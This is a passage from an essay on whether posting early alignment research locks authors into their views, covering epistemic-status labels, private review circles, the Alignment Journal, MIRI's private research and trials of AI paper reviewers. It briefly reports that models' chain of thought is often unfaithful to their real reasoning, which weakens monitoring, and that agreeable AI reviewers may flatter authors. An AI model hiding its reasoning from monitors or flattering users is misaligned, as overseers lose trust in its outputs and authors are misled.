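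About two and a half years after his first posts on the subject, an argument changed Turner's mind. The theorems remained true, but the weak point was the step from the proofs to real AI systems. Academic reviewers could check the proofs, while forum readers were at least as well placed to question that step. Turner's reversal is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with a strong version of lock-in, since he had published on the subject repeatedly, under his own name, and to some acclaim.

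John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has revised his alignment plan at regular intervals. *The Plan*, which he posted in December 2021, proposed clearing up basic confusions about what an agent is and then building an AI that learns human values and acts on them. A year later, he put off choosing what to aim an AI at until researchers could read the concepts inside it. The 2023 version centred on natural abstraction, the hypothesis that different minds learning about the same world arrive at many of the same concepts.

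The 2024 update reported that Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell had spent three or four months trying to build an image editor based on their theory, so that users could change an image by changing concepts inside the network that generated it. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from it that they came to consider the project a pretty major mistake. They kept the theory, though, and the 2025 update again built on the 2023 version. Wentworth said the plan had not changed very much in recent years.

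Outsiders can't easily tell whether that stability reflects good judgement or attachment. The failed editor was weak evidence against the theory, since it was a deliberately hasty attempt that could have failed for many other reasons. The yearly posts do let readers compare each version with the last, whereas few people would have noticed if Wentworth had quietly stopped mentioning value learning.

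### Twenty-five posts from Refine

The Refine incubator, which the AI company Conjecture ran in 2022, made early posting part of its training. Its organiser, Adam Shimi, set days for the five participants to publish posts. In *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week*, he explained that for the third of these he cared more about participants generating ideas and seeking feedback than about how readable their posts were. Four of the five posted something, and the fifth was trying out a research support role.

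Refine's goal was to produce researchers with their own, radically different approaches to alignment. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judged that none of the five participants had met this goal. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly. Together they had published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which Shimi found exciting.

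Shimi attributed Refine's shortcomings to its recruitment, its participants and its use of time, rather than to early posting. Refine had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were alike in many ways, and he saw no chance of a linguist or a sociologist applying. Each participant needed to improve in at least one of four respects, such as coping with the difficulties of independent research or being able to make mistakes and update. The programme had also spent too little time finding holes in participants' models of alignment and surveying existing work.

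The result of zero out of five would be weak evidence even if Shimi had not blamed anything for it. If each participant had a 10% chance of producing a radically new approach, all five would fail 59% of the time (0.9^5 = 0.59). With a 20% chance each, they would all fail 33% of the time. Zero successes would be surprising at the usual 5% threshold only if each person's chance was about 45% or higher, which hardly anyone would expect of a short programme. There was also no comparison group that did everything else but kept its drafts private.

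Most importantly, Shimi was measuring originality, whereas early posting is meant to bring correction. An author could publish a derivative idea, get an excellent objection and abandon the idea within a week, and that would have counted as a failure by Refine's standard. A better test would be to check which of the 25 posts received sound objections and what their authors did next. In a leaving survey, participants said the programme had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done, and several alignment researchers thought the participants had come to understand the problem deeply. That is mildly encouraging, but it doesn't separate the effect of posting from that of weeks of discussion and mentoring.

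Shimi also changed his mind about the goal of training people to find new directions. He came to think that it left the hardest questions to someone else, and he decided to work on those questions with his own team at Conjecture and not to run a second group.

### The ideas that leave no record

These histories include many people who changed their minds, partly because reversals announced in posts with titles like "Takeaways" or "Negative Results" are easy to find. Authors who still believe a refuted idea usually write nothing about it, or write another post that assumes it is true.

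Suppose later evidence refutes 100 published ideas. If 50 of the authors give up their idea and a fifth of those say so, there will be 10 announcements. If lock-in is much stronger and only 25 give up, the same fraction will produce 5. In both cases, someone who collects announcements will find only open-minded authors. To tell the cases apart, they would need to know how many ideas had failed, and nobody keeps that list. Authors who gave up silently, as scientists in the Loss-of-Confidence Project's survey usually had, make this harder because they look the same from outside as those who never gave up.

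ARC and Wentworth are partial exceptions, since both kept their central aims and still described them in public every year or so. Such regular reporting is unusual, and people who expect to do it may be more willing to revise their ideas than people who don't, or may just be better at presenting a lack of change as a considered choice. The sample also leans towards well-known researchers and organisations, whose posts attract more criticism than a newcomer's would.

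These cases also don't show what each author would have done without publishing. Redwood's follow-up tests would have found the same failures if the first post had never been published. ARC's own staff could have broken its strategies in private, as they had before December 2021. Turner might have reached his objection sooner if he had never had a paper to defend, or he might never have reached it without years of arguing with readers. Only Dalrymple's estimate quantifies such a comparison, and it concerns how he came to have an idea, not how readily he would have given one up.

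## Do statements of uncertainty keep a view provisional?

Many authors on LessWrong and the EA Forum put an epistemic status at the top of a post to admit that it may be wrong. Writing one takes a minute or two, so it would be an easy way to guard against premature commitment if it worked.

### From belief tags to free text

Raemon (2018), in *[Feature Idea] Epistemic Status*, proposed that LessWrong give authors a menu with the options "exploratory", "my best guess" and "authoritative". Authors could leave it blank or add an explanation. A commenter called quanticle traced the practice to the blogger muflax, who tagged posts as strongly believed, partially believed or not believed. Another blogger, gwern, replaced these tags with words that American intelligence analysts use to express probability. Scott Alexander, whose blog many LessWrong users read, then turned the tags into free text.

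Issa Rice collected early explanations of confidence tags. In one, an author had changed his mind about some old texts and wanted to keep them, but worried that people would think he still endorsed them. Gwern also used a separate tag for how complete a page was. The distinction is useful because an author can be sure of rough notes and doubtful about a polished essay.

By 2018, quanticle ignored most epistemic statuses because authors used them to show off their wit. Another commenter complained that interpreting them took a lot of shared culture. Others disliked Raemon's menu of three labels, and one compared it to a multiple-choice test where every answer is slightly wrong. Quanticle replied that losing nuance is worse for the writer but helps readers compare posts. Raemon had not tried the labels on a sample of existing posts when someone asked about it.

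Authors were still writing their own statements of uncertainty in 2026. One post in Nanda's Alignment Forum listing, about how well GPT-6 Astra reasons without writing out its steps, opens with a summary full of precise figures and gives its epistemic status only after it, so anyone who reads only the summary misses the warning.

### Amnesties and lab meetings

The EA Forum held two Draft Amnesty Weeks in 2025. *Announcing Draft Amnesty Week (October 13-19)* advertised the second as a week for posts that were unfinished, uncertain or below their authors' usual standard. Toby Tremlett, who ran the February 2026 event, offered authors "reputational cover" in *Draft Amnesty* (2026). A coloured tag marked each draft and readers could filter out all drafts, but voting worked as usual.

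AI companies have adopted similar notices. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) asks readers to treat its results like those of a colleague talking "for a few minutes at a lab meeting", the same wording used in *Circuits Updates* (2023). Google DeepMind's interpretability team began its own series in 2024 and credited Anthropic's updates as the inspiration. OpenAI's *Hello World* describes the company's alignment blog as a "lab notebook" for ideas too early, narrow or fast-moving for a full paper, but also promises that posts will be rigorous.

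A label might tell readers how far to rely on a post, make it easier for the author to back down, or show critics which claims are weakest. In its notice, Anthropic asks readers to rely on the results less than they would on a mature paper. But the notice has stayed the same for three years, so it can't show critics which of this month's results is shakiest, something a colleague at a real lab meeting could ask.

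### What readers do with a warning

Nobody seems to have tested whether an epistemic status changes how much readers believe a forum post. The closest experiments are about misinformation. People often keep relying on a claim after learning that it was false, even when they remember the correction. A detailed advance warning about this tendency reduced that reliance but didn't eliminate it, and a general reminder that publishers don't always check facts helped even less. If forum readers react similarly, a specific label should work better than "rough thoughts". But they may ignore labels more often than the participants ignored corrections, because a label only marks a claim as possibly false.

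Stating a confidence level can also backfire. Google DeepMind researchers gave people AI assistance in checking facts. Shah and Farquhar (2026) report in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that evidence found by the AI helped a lot, but adding details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust it too much, which lowered their accuracy. Readers may treat a human author differently, but writing "70% confident" could still make an author look careful without giving readers anything to check.

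An EA Forum explainer, *Epistemic status*, warns that readers often accept a high-status author's conclusions even when the author labels them rough. It advises very uncertain authors to repeat their doubts in the body of the post. It also describes how a group can mistake one person's opinion for several. Suppose B believes something only because A does, and C believes it because A and B both do. A and B then notice that C agrees and become more confident, although only A had evidence. B could have prevented this by writing "I'm relying on A", which in this case would help readers more than stating a probability.

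### Easier to publish, or easier to retract?

The best testimony that labels help authors comes from the blogger Devon Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*. She had written a well-researched piece arguing that totalitarian government might make sense in a very small state such as Singapore, but left it in a folder for years because she could argue the opposite equally well. When a friend asked about it, she realised that she was comfortable discussing the idea because she could say how unsure she was, and that she could do the same in writing. She then began using epistemic statuses in most of her posts.

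Zuegel thinks a label lets people explore an odd idea without staking their identity on it, so that contrary evidence feels less like a personal attack. This is plausible, but her story is about becoming willing to publish, and she doesn't describe a case where a label made it easier to give up a published claim. The evidence from Draft Amnesty is also about willingness to publish. Tremlett once used it to release a polished post that had taken months, and wouldn't have posted it otherwise.

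If a label makes publishing easier but not retraction, it could even increase lock-in, because more half-tested views would appear under their authors' names. Lew and Flanagin found that disappearing posts committed people about as much as permanent ones, which is a reason to doubt that informality alone makes much difference.

Very broad labels can also hide changes in an author's confidence. Jozdien tells readers of *Alignment Stream of Thought* to expect "low-to-middling confidence in any conclusions drawn". This is honest, and it lets Jozdien easily back away from any post in the series. But the notice would still be accurate if Jozdien's confidence in one idea fell from 50% to 20%, so readers could not tell from it that anything had changed. An author who wants to record such changes needs a label specific enough to become false when they happen.

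### Telling critics where to aim

Raemon wanted authors to state their confidence in a separate label rather than through the tone of their writing. Sarah Constantin, another blogger, had written a post that sounded much surer than she was, and some readers complained. She replied that she found it harder to think while making her words sound modest enough. With a separate label, an author can state a claim sharply enough for someone to refute it. One commenter, by contrast, found that choosing suitably cautious words helped him work out what he meant.

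Even a precise probability gives critics little help in finding the doubtful steps if it covers a whole argument. Suppose two authors are each about 60% confident in a conclusion that depends on five independent steps. One is 90% sure of every step, which gives 0.9^5, or about 0.59. The other is certain of four steps and 59% sure of the fifth. A critic should check all five steps of the first argument but only the fifth step of the second, and can't tell this from the overall probability.

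Rohan Subramani's post on GPT-6 Astra has a more useful caveat. Subramani asked the model chains of factual questions without letting it reason in writing, then suggested that someone else add error bars or try more models. A reader could add the error bars in a few minutes. On one question about a capital on the Danube, the model was right in 70% of 50 attempts, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. It scored 62% on a version that made it work out the river from the city of Ulm. The eight-point gap could easily be due to chance, so this pair of questions is poor evidence that the extra step made the problem harder.

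The same post shows how a caveat can excuse carelessness. Subramani thought the labels on a chart might be off by one, but admitted to being "too lazy to check carefully or change it right now". Readers are better off knowing this, but Subramani could have checked once and saved every careful reader the trouble. Zuegel also admits that stating her effort at the top lets her get away with less polished work. That is reasonable when only the style suffers, but not when the argument depends on a fact she hasn't checked.

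Some labels discourage criticism. The EA Forum's *Draft Amnesty (2026)* (2026) offers a notice that writers can paste into their posts, with a choice of three requests for feedback. One invites readers to "fire away", another asks for the usual constructive comments, and the third welcomes comments that develop the idea but says that criticism of the argument "won't be as useful at this time". Someone who is brainstorming may have good reason to choose the third, but they give up early correction by doing so.

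By 25 February, the EA Forum page listed 11 drafts, excluding the organiser's threads and a post by someone who refused to take part. Most of the drafts had received replies, with between 0 and 12 comments each and a median of 5. These counts were early, and they don't show whether anyone found a serious mistake.

Critics also have to see the work. In the discussion of *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a reader asked whether OpenAI would copy its posts to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where that reader was more likely to see them. A company can sincerely invite feedback but get little if the people best able to object read a different site.

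### Showing the work and pitching it

Andy Matuschak's *Pitching out corrupts within* gives a reason to consider the whole post, not just the statement of uncertainty at the top. Matuschak, who studies tools for thinking, argues that people working on a hard question need to notice inconvenient details, such as an outlying data point that may lead to the breakthrough. He doesn't think anyone can write slanted messages to other people about their "great progress" without becoming blind to what is happening.

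In *Work with the garage door up*, Matuschak suggests letting people watch the work from day to day, including the ways it isn't working, instead of using an account mostly to announce finished projects. He expects openness about difficulties to create a feedback loop that rewards scepticism and honesty. He supports this with experience and argument, but no data.

The distinction explains why a modest label may change so little. An essay labelled "exploratory" is still a pitch if it presents every consideration in favour of one conclusion. A log of three failed attempts shows the work even without a label. Writing the pitch also takes days of looking for supporting reasons, while adding the label takes a minute, so the pitch probably has more influence on what the author believes.

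Matuschak works under easier conditions than a forum author. In *About these notes*, he tells visitors that he writes mostly for himself and that a confusing note probably wasn't meant for them. He provides no index, and people have to follow a link to find a starting point. Forum authors compete for votes on a shared front page, and few strangers will vote for a post they can't follow. Public writing may also encourage a more confident tone, as it seemed to among Gonzales and Hancock's student bloggers.

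LessWrong and the Alignment Forum let people show their work in quick takes and rough series, and readers upvote some of it, but a forum can allow this kind of writing and still reward persuasion more. If Rohin Shah had kept a daily log instead of opening *Value Learning* with two chapters of persuasion, he would have shown his doubts sooner, but probably to fewer readers.

Matuschak quotes the designer Maggie Appleton, who says that people who learn in public seem more competent than they are, and he agrees from experience. An author could therefore display uncertainty partly to impress people. The display is probably still useful if it includes a failed experiment or a step the author can't justify, because readers can act on those.

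### When a claim travels without its label

People who cite a post usually repeat its claim without its statement of uncertainty. Shah and Farquhar describe a view that lost its qualifications. A couple of years before writing, they often heard that a model's chain of thought (the text it produces while working through a problem) was unfaithful to its real reasoning and therefore effectively useless for monitoring. They agreed that it was frequently unfaithful, but thought this happened mostly on easy tasks, where the model doesn't need the text to reach the answer.

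Anthropic's researchers made a narrower claim in 2025. In their summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, they wrote that models don't always put their reasoning into words accurately, which casts doubt on whether monitoring it will be enough to catch safety problems reliably. Concluding from this that monitoring is "useless" means ignoring the words "always", "enough" and "reliably". Shah and Farquhar don't trace the origin of the stronger opinion, so it may have formed earlier and from other work. They also credit their own team with helping to correct it, which gave them some interest in describing it as mistaken.

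Hedges can disappear within a single team as well. In Google DeepMind's third informal update, Joshua Engels and colleagues wrote that most of a model's safety properties seemed to come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or training on example answers. In the fourth, they said SFT caused many of them. They narrowed "most" to "many" but dropped the hedge about cause, perhaps because they had more evidence by then. In their July summary, Shah and Farquhar listed work on the subject under the title *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, without mentioning that the team had published it informally.

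Where an organisation puts its notice also affects whether readers see it. Anthropic explains at the foot of its alignment blog's index that the blog is for research notes and early findings. The index lists those notes alongside major papers such as *Sleeper Agents*. Someone who follows a link straight to one note may never see the explanation.

These examples don't show how often hedges disappear, but even small losses would add up. If each person who repeated a claim had an 80% chance of keeping its hedge, the hedge would have about a 51% chance (0.8^3) of surviving three retellings.

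### Rewriting a vague label

One sample label in *Epistemic status* reads "just figuring things out, really uncertain". The explainer suggests that such a note might encourage readers to point out flaws, and to do so more generously. It also recommends giving the author's effort, possible biases, qualifications, feedback so far and cruxes. Suppose the author of an invented alignment post started with the vague label and replaced it with this one:

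> I think there is a 60% chance that teaching a language model to admit mistakes in short conversations makes it hide at least a quarter fewer failures in long coding tasks. I spent 14 hours on this, including four testing one small model. The weakest step is my assumption that larger models will behave like that one. If they don't, I'd drop to about 45%. My estimate depends most on models usually detecting their own failures. If they mostly don't, I'd drop below 10%. I'll review this on 1 March 2027 and add a note saying what changed, or that nothing did.

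A critic now knows that showing the small model to be unrepresentative would weaken the claim, while showing that models don't notice their own failures would nearly refute it. Readers can also check whether the author's probabilities are consistent. If c is the author's confidence in the crux, the claim's probability can be at most c + 0.1(1 − c), even if the claim is certain when the crux holds. A probability of 60% therefore requires c to be at least 0.56. If a commenter's evidence persuades the author that c is only 0.3, the author can't consistently give the claim more than 37%.

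If the author accepts the evidence but stays at 60%, anyone can point out the inconsistency, whereas the vague label would have been consistent with any response. The review date gives the author an occasion to report a change of mind they had not announced, although they do not have to keep to that date.

The better label takes longer to write, and a made-up number can mislead. An author who has never put numbers on their beliefs might choose 60% because it sounds modest, then feel obliged to defend it. Raemon worried that too many options would paralyse authors, and five required fields could do the same. For a quick take, a rough probability and the crux are probably enough.

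The author should also put the uncertainty in the sentence that people are most likely to quote. If a post says "Training models to admit mistakes reduces hidden failures" and labels the claim as uncertain elsewhere, people can quote it without the label. They would have to delete the doubt themselves if the sentence began with "I'd bet slightly better than even that".

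## What do private drafts and review circles catch, and what do they miss?

An author who doubts an idea can show it to fewer people instead of posting it with a warning. Each stage between a private note and a public post adds people who might spot a mistake, but also makes the idea a little harder to take back.

### Drafts with no readers

Holden Karnofsky, the ARC board member who encouraged people to enter its contest, described his use of private drafts in a 2022 blog post, *Learning By Writing*. He reads a little about a question, then writes the case for whatever answer he favours, knowing he has chosen it too early. He lists the weaknesses of that case, reads more about one of them, and revises his answer or switches sides. He repeats this many times before asking for feedback.

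Writing a private draft can expose a step that doesn't follow or a word whose meaning changes partway through. The author can then discard the draft without explaining why to anyone. But the author won't notice that the draft omits an argument they have never heard, and the draft won't include assumptions that seem too obvious to write down.

Karnofsky deliberately takes a position before he knows much. This looks risky because Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger found signs of bolstering even among anonymous participants. His method includes listing the position's weaknesses, a step that busy authors will be tempted to skip. Without it, the method would be little more than practice in defending a first guess.

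A draft can also stay private for too long. Devon Zuegel's essay on very small states sat in a folder for years, so nobody could tell her what was wrong with it.

### From a shared document to a circle

The next stage is usually an online document that two or three people can comment on. A reader can take a few seconds to write "I don't follow this" beside a sentence, and the comment doesn't have to make sense to strangers. If the idea fails, the author needs to send those readers a short message at most.

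Nobody knows how much alignment research goes through private drafts. In the 2019 LessWrong discussion of why specialists stayed silent, one participant asked whether researchers were talking anywhere besides private Google Docs. Wei Dai knew only of a quiet mailing list run by the Future of Humanity Institute and used mostly by the institute's own researchers.

In another LessWrong discussion, a participant proposed sharing some results at first with a review circle of about 5 to 20 readers, to prevent misuse rather than embarrassment. Publishing a method that solves one part of alignment could do harm, even if the method works as described, because a company might mistake it for a complete solution. A second participant replied that the author could publish the flaws alongside the method, and that anyone who hides partial solutions is betting on finding a complete one without outside help.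 The first agreed that sharing is usually best, but pointed out that listing a flaw does little good if readers don't believe it matters.

Some review circles include many experts. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) from a document written for colleagues about a month earlier. He thanks 19 people for discussions, comments and feedback, including several of the field's best-known researchers. An author with that many expert readers may have little need for a forum to find basic errors.

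The acknowledgement doesn't show what any of the 19 objected to or what Hubinger changed. Even a strong circle can miss things, and a good critic on the list may not have checked every page. Rohin Shah was an early reader of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the 2019 series by Hubinger and several co-authors, and still found small errors in it after publication. Perhaps he had read a different version or had concentrated on the main argument.

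Withdrawing an idea also becomes harder as the circle grows. An author who drops an idea after showing it to 19 colleagues will keep meeting people who remember it. Lew and Flanagin's study of social media suggests that close acquaintances may do more than strangers to make people feel committed. So a private circle may spare an author public embarrassment without leaving them much freer to change their mind than posting publicly would.

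### Five times faster

Shah gave a rare estimate of how much time private discussion can save. He and Alex Turner had been arguing in the comments of a post about impact measures, which are ways of limiting how much an AI system changes the world while it pursues a goal. They switched to private messages, and Shah estimated that this brought them to a shared understanding about five times faster than long forum comments would have.

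He offered this as one of the more extreme examples, and he was guessing how long the public version would have taken. Still, even half the time saved would matter to researchers who already found that comments took too long to write.

When another participant asked what had made the difference, Shah said he thought the real-time replies had mattered most. He thought privacy and the chat format had helped somewhat, because people expect a forum comment to go into some depth and justify its claims. In the chat, he could state things without justification, as long as Turner understood them, and explain only the points they disagreed on. It made no difference to him that no one else was taking part.

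Most of the speed therefore didn't depend on secrecy. Two people could exchange short messages in public and keep much of the benefit, if they were willing to look terse and sloppy to everyone else.

The same shortcuts made the conversation almost useless to outsiders. Shah called it uniquely bad for introducing new people to the subject, and wasn't sure he would understand it himself two months later. He then posted a summary, so readers at least got the result. Dai pointed out that when nobody posts the transcript, readers can't ask questions about it, learn how experts argue, or notice an error that both sides are making. Reaching a shared understanding quickly doesn't protect against such errors.

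### Private argument, public summary

Formal confidential review can combine these two steps. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay's Alignment Journal grew out of the ILIAD conference series, which first tried the idea on a small scale.

ILIAD (2025) reported that its organisers took more than eight months to publish nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference. They had randomly assigned each author two submissions to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. A draft sent to two randomly chosen specialists may well get worse criticism than one sent to a friend who knows the subject.

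For the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, the organisers posted submissions publicly, let anyone send in a review, and kept the discussion between authors and reviewers private. They offered $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one. For each accepted paper, one reviewer could earn another $100 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely audience. The total came to about $850 a paper.

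There was very little conflict between authors and reviewers over these abstracts, though the organisers had expected more. First reports arrived promptly, but replies after the conference were slow. The organisers couldn't tell whether the money or the conference deadline had sped up the first reports. They had not yet paid the reviewers when they described the trial in April 2026, so any effect of the money came from the promise of payment. They also had not yet asked the reviewers what they thought of the scheme.

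The published abstracts show what a careful reader can add. Daniel Herrmann reviewed a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory, which Dai had worked out with the help of forums. Herrmann warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and noted that the framework treats two agents who see different things the same as one agent who might see either. Rif Saurous reviewed a model of how general abilities emerge as AI systems grow, and pointed out that nothing in the model learns and that the paper doesn't explain why general abilities appear so suddenly above a certain size. Readers can use these warnings to decide how far to trust each paper, which they couldn't do with a score of 60 karma. However, the organisers chose these examples to advertise the idea.

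### How the journal plans to review

The journal plans to keep reviewers anonymous during the discussion, then publish their names by default if it accepts the paper. The editor will ask one reviewer to write the abstract. Authors don't have to endorse the abstract, and they can withdraw the paper if they can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change something they object to.

Reviewers will probably earn between $500 and $2,000. Under one possible formula, they would get $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, plus $100 for each week they finish before a four-week deadline and $300 for the abstract. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600 ($100 + $400 + $100). An excellent review of the same paper, delivered two weeks early with the abstract, would earn $1,500 ($1,000 + $200 + $300). The founders think an average of about $3,000 a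 paper is reasonable because they estimate a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

Paying reviewers could also cause problems. Reviewers might suspect that editors pay more for favourable reports, and editors might overpay people they know. Many government researchers and foreign students can't accept payment, so the founders plan to let reviewers give the money to charity.

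The founders hope confidentiality will make exchanges more honest and less defensive, and let junior reviewers criticise a senior author without fear of reprisal. They admit that it also lets lazy reviewers escape the consequences of poor work, and that readers can't look into a dispute for themselves.

Tetlock's experiments give some support to the hope that private exchanges are less defensive, but a single stranger was enough to make people in the experiments defensive. An author answering two anonymous reviewers and an editor also has an audience, which will decide whether to publish the paper. Keeping the exchange private may reduce the pressure to defend a position, but won't remove it.

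Other editors have chosen transparent review, in which a journal publishes some or all of the reports, replies and decisions. Scholastica's *Making peer review more transparent to add value* presents the journal Collabra: Psychology's reasons for switching to it. Scholastica sells software to journals, so it isn't neutral, but readers of an ordinary journal have reason to wonder what reviewers asked and what the authors had to change. A reviewer abstract answers only some of that, and one person decides what goes into it. Comparing the two systems properly would mean sending similar papers through both and checking which led authors to correct more errors.

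Reviewers can also become attached to a view. The founders concede that a reviewer may just repeat their first report in the abstract, and that revising it thoroughly is "psychologically taxing" because it makes a change of mind explicit. Confidentiality during the discussion may help, but the reviewer must still back down in front of the author, the editor and the other reviewers.

### Too late for a first idea

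*The Alignment Journal* opened to all submissions on 22 October 2026. That day, its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Three of the papers' nine reviewer places were filled, and two papers had no reviewer. The homepage invites researchers to nominate themselves as reviewers, which might bring in a critic the editors don't know of.

The Alignment Journal keeps its review discussion private, but with few exceptions it requires authors to post the paper on a public preprint server under their own names. This is awkward for anyone hoping to test an unfinished idea in private, because the claim is public from the start. Authors can still withdraw the paper from the journal, but by then strangers may have read it and colleagues may have cited it.

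The journal also publishes reviewer abstracts only for papers it accepts. The objection that gets a paper rejected may be the most useful part of the review, but outsiders will see it only if a reviewer chooses to adapt their comments and post them. Readers will be able to tell that a paper was under review and never appeared, but they won't learn why.

### Who is missing from the circle

Adding readers to a review circle helps less if they all think alike. Suppose an author has 12 readers, each with an independent 20% chance of catching any flaw that doesn't depend on an assumption they all share. At least one reader will catch such a flaw 93% of the time (1 − 0.8^12). But if half of all flaws do depend on a shared assumption, and none of the readers can see those, the circle catches only about 47% of all flaws.

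Twelve more readers of the same kind would raise this to 50%. One outsider who doesn't share the assumption, and has the same 20% chance of catching any given flaw, would raise it to 57%. These invented numbers illustrate why Shah's "viewpoint X" matters as much in a private circle as on a forum, and perhaps more. A forum post at least reaches the occasional dissenter, whereas authors usually choose private reviewers they trust who already understand the idea.

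Authors may also write to please those readers, as people did in the experiments on known audiences. Someone who knows that a respected colleague dislikes utility functions may remove them from a draft before anyone has explained what is wrong with them. Reviewers can defer to authors too. A junior researcher commenting on a manager's document has good reason to correct the typos without challenging the premise, and unlike the journal's reviewers, they must comment under their own name.

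Private review has a different drawback for people outside the circle. Participants in the 2019 discussion worried that private conversations were bad for newcomers, and Dai wanted to be able to listen in on researchers who saw the field differently. A newcomer doesn't have 19 expert colleagues who can comment on a draft. The more that established researchers settle in private, the less newcomers can learn about which arguments have already failed. Their first posts will then repeat those arguments and look naive.

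### MIRI keeps its research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had begun a new research programme in 2017, tried privacy on a much larger scale. In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) explained why it would share less of its work by default. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted the new rule that most results would "remain internal-only unless there is an explicit decision to release" them. MIRI worried that open publication might help someone build a superintelligent machine that nobody could control.

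Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private research Nate Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares had hoped to find practical foundations for an AI system that people could align without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train modern neural networks. Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the research to make it their main focus.

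The failure of MIRI's project is only weak evidence against working without outside critics. Soares was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory, and each is a plausible explanation that doesn't involve secrecy. Projects that try to replace the foundations of a field usually fail, and this one was looking for an alternative to gradient descent while systems trained that way were improving very quickly. If such a project had a 90% chance of failing in public and a 95% chance in private, its failure would be almost no evidence about which policy was better.

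MIRI also published some research in the same period, which allows a rough comparison. MIRI (2020) picked out two pieces of that year's public work as the most interesting. *Cartesian Frames*, by Scott Garrabrant, studies how to draw the line between an agent and its environment. *Infra-Bayesianism*, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, extends decision theory to agents whose hypotheses don't include the true state of the world. Demski's ODYSSEY paper drew on Garrabrant's frames five years later. This shows an advantage of publishing, since outsiders can't build on research they haven't seen. It doesn't show that outside criticism would have rescued the private project, and MIRI may have chosen to publish work that was already going well.

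The project is mildly encouraging evidence about lock-in, because its leaders gave up their main hope after about three years and said so plainly. This fits the idea that unpublished views are easier to abandon, although MIRI had publicly announced the new direction and recruited people to work on it. In a sense, it took on some of the burden of a public commitment, but readers couldn't criticize the details because they knew only that MIRI was hopeful.

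The secrecy also limited what anyone could learn from the failure. In its next strategy update, in 2024, MIRI repeated Soares's verdict and argued that it should drop beliefs and strategies that turn out to be wrong. That is a good rule, but outsiders can't judge whether MIRI followed it promptly or a year late. A researcher with a similar idea today has little way of knowing whether MIRI already tried it.

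Keeping research private also takes effort. According to a LessWrong commenter, MIRI had earlier spent almost six months deciding whether to release its work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. When research is private by default, researchers have to make a decision like that every time they want to publish.

### AI systems as first readers

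An author can now get private criticism from an AI system within minutes, without using up a colleague's patience or showing anyone a silly mistake. The Alignment Journal's founders have surveyed several trials of AI reviewers, but almost all of those trials used papers much more finished than a rough alignment idea.

In the largest trial of AI review, at the major AI conference AAAI-26, all 22,977 papers under full review received a clearly labelled AI review with no score or recommendation. All the reviews together took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and conference reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine measures. On a scale from −2 to +2, the AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points that nobody had considered. They were rated worse for overemphasising minor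 issues, by 0.38 points, and for making technical errors, by 0.22.

Among reviewers, 46.6% said the AI caught problems that people would struggle to catch, and 49.4% said it missed problems that people would catch. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation. The most frequent complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and significance poorly. The survey collected opinions from people who chose to respond, and authors were more favourable than reviewers, so it measures satisfaction better than accuracy.

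The conference's researchers also ran a more objective test. They used a language model to plant errors in 120 papers from the previous year's conference, producing 783 altered versions. Their system, which made separate passes for different kinds of error, had a detection rate averaging 21 percentage points higher than that of a single request to a language model. Each pass was best at catching the type of error it targeted. An author who asks a chatbot "what do you think of this?" therefore probably gets a much weaker review than one who asks separately about the definitions, the inferences and the evidence.

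Smaller trials had similar results. Editors at NEJM AI, a medical journal, used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as extra reviewers for reports of clinical trials. The models found design flaws and statistical oddities, such as a poorly justified sample size, that some human reviewers had missed. The editors used them only on papers they already expected to accept, so the trial provides little evidence about weak or confused drafts. The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, found that ratings from the strongest models agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. It had only 33 to 45 pairs to compare, and matching human agreement is a fairly low standard because human reviewers often disagree.

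An experiment at the ICLR 2025 conference tested whether people act on private criticism. An AI system read more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews and sent the reviewers optional suggestions before the papers' authors saw the reviews. It flagged vague remarks, unprofessional language and objections already answered in the paper. Most reviewers who received suggestions changed nothing, but 27% revised their reviews, and independent judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time.

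The journal's founders think language models are already good at catching errors that an expert can confirm by reading a paragraph or two, such as a bad inference or a neglected standard objection. They trust the models less with questions that require understanding a long document as a whole. An AI reader that checked every line of Alex Turner's proofs about power-seeking might have found no errors, because the problem was how people applied the proofs. The models in these trials are mostly from 2025, so current ones probably miss less, but nobody appears to have run similar trials on rough conceptual arguments about alignment.

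AI reviewers can also keep raising objections indefinitely. When the researcher César Hidalgo tried a commercial service called Reviewer3, it gave better technical comments than ordinary chatbots but raised new objections every time he submitted the paper. Authors may never publish if they treat each objection as a reason to wait, but they may miss an important one if they learn to ignore them. The journal plans to show human reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that it doesn't influence what they look for. Authors could similarly write down their own doubts before asking for AI feedback.

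Praise may be the bigger risk. Students in Walther's study showed the largest gap in self-image when a supposed computer program agreed with them. An author whose chatbot keeps agreeing could become attached to an idea that no other person has read.

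## Can a researcher commit to a method instead of a conclusion?

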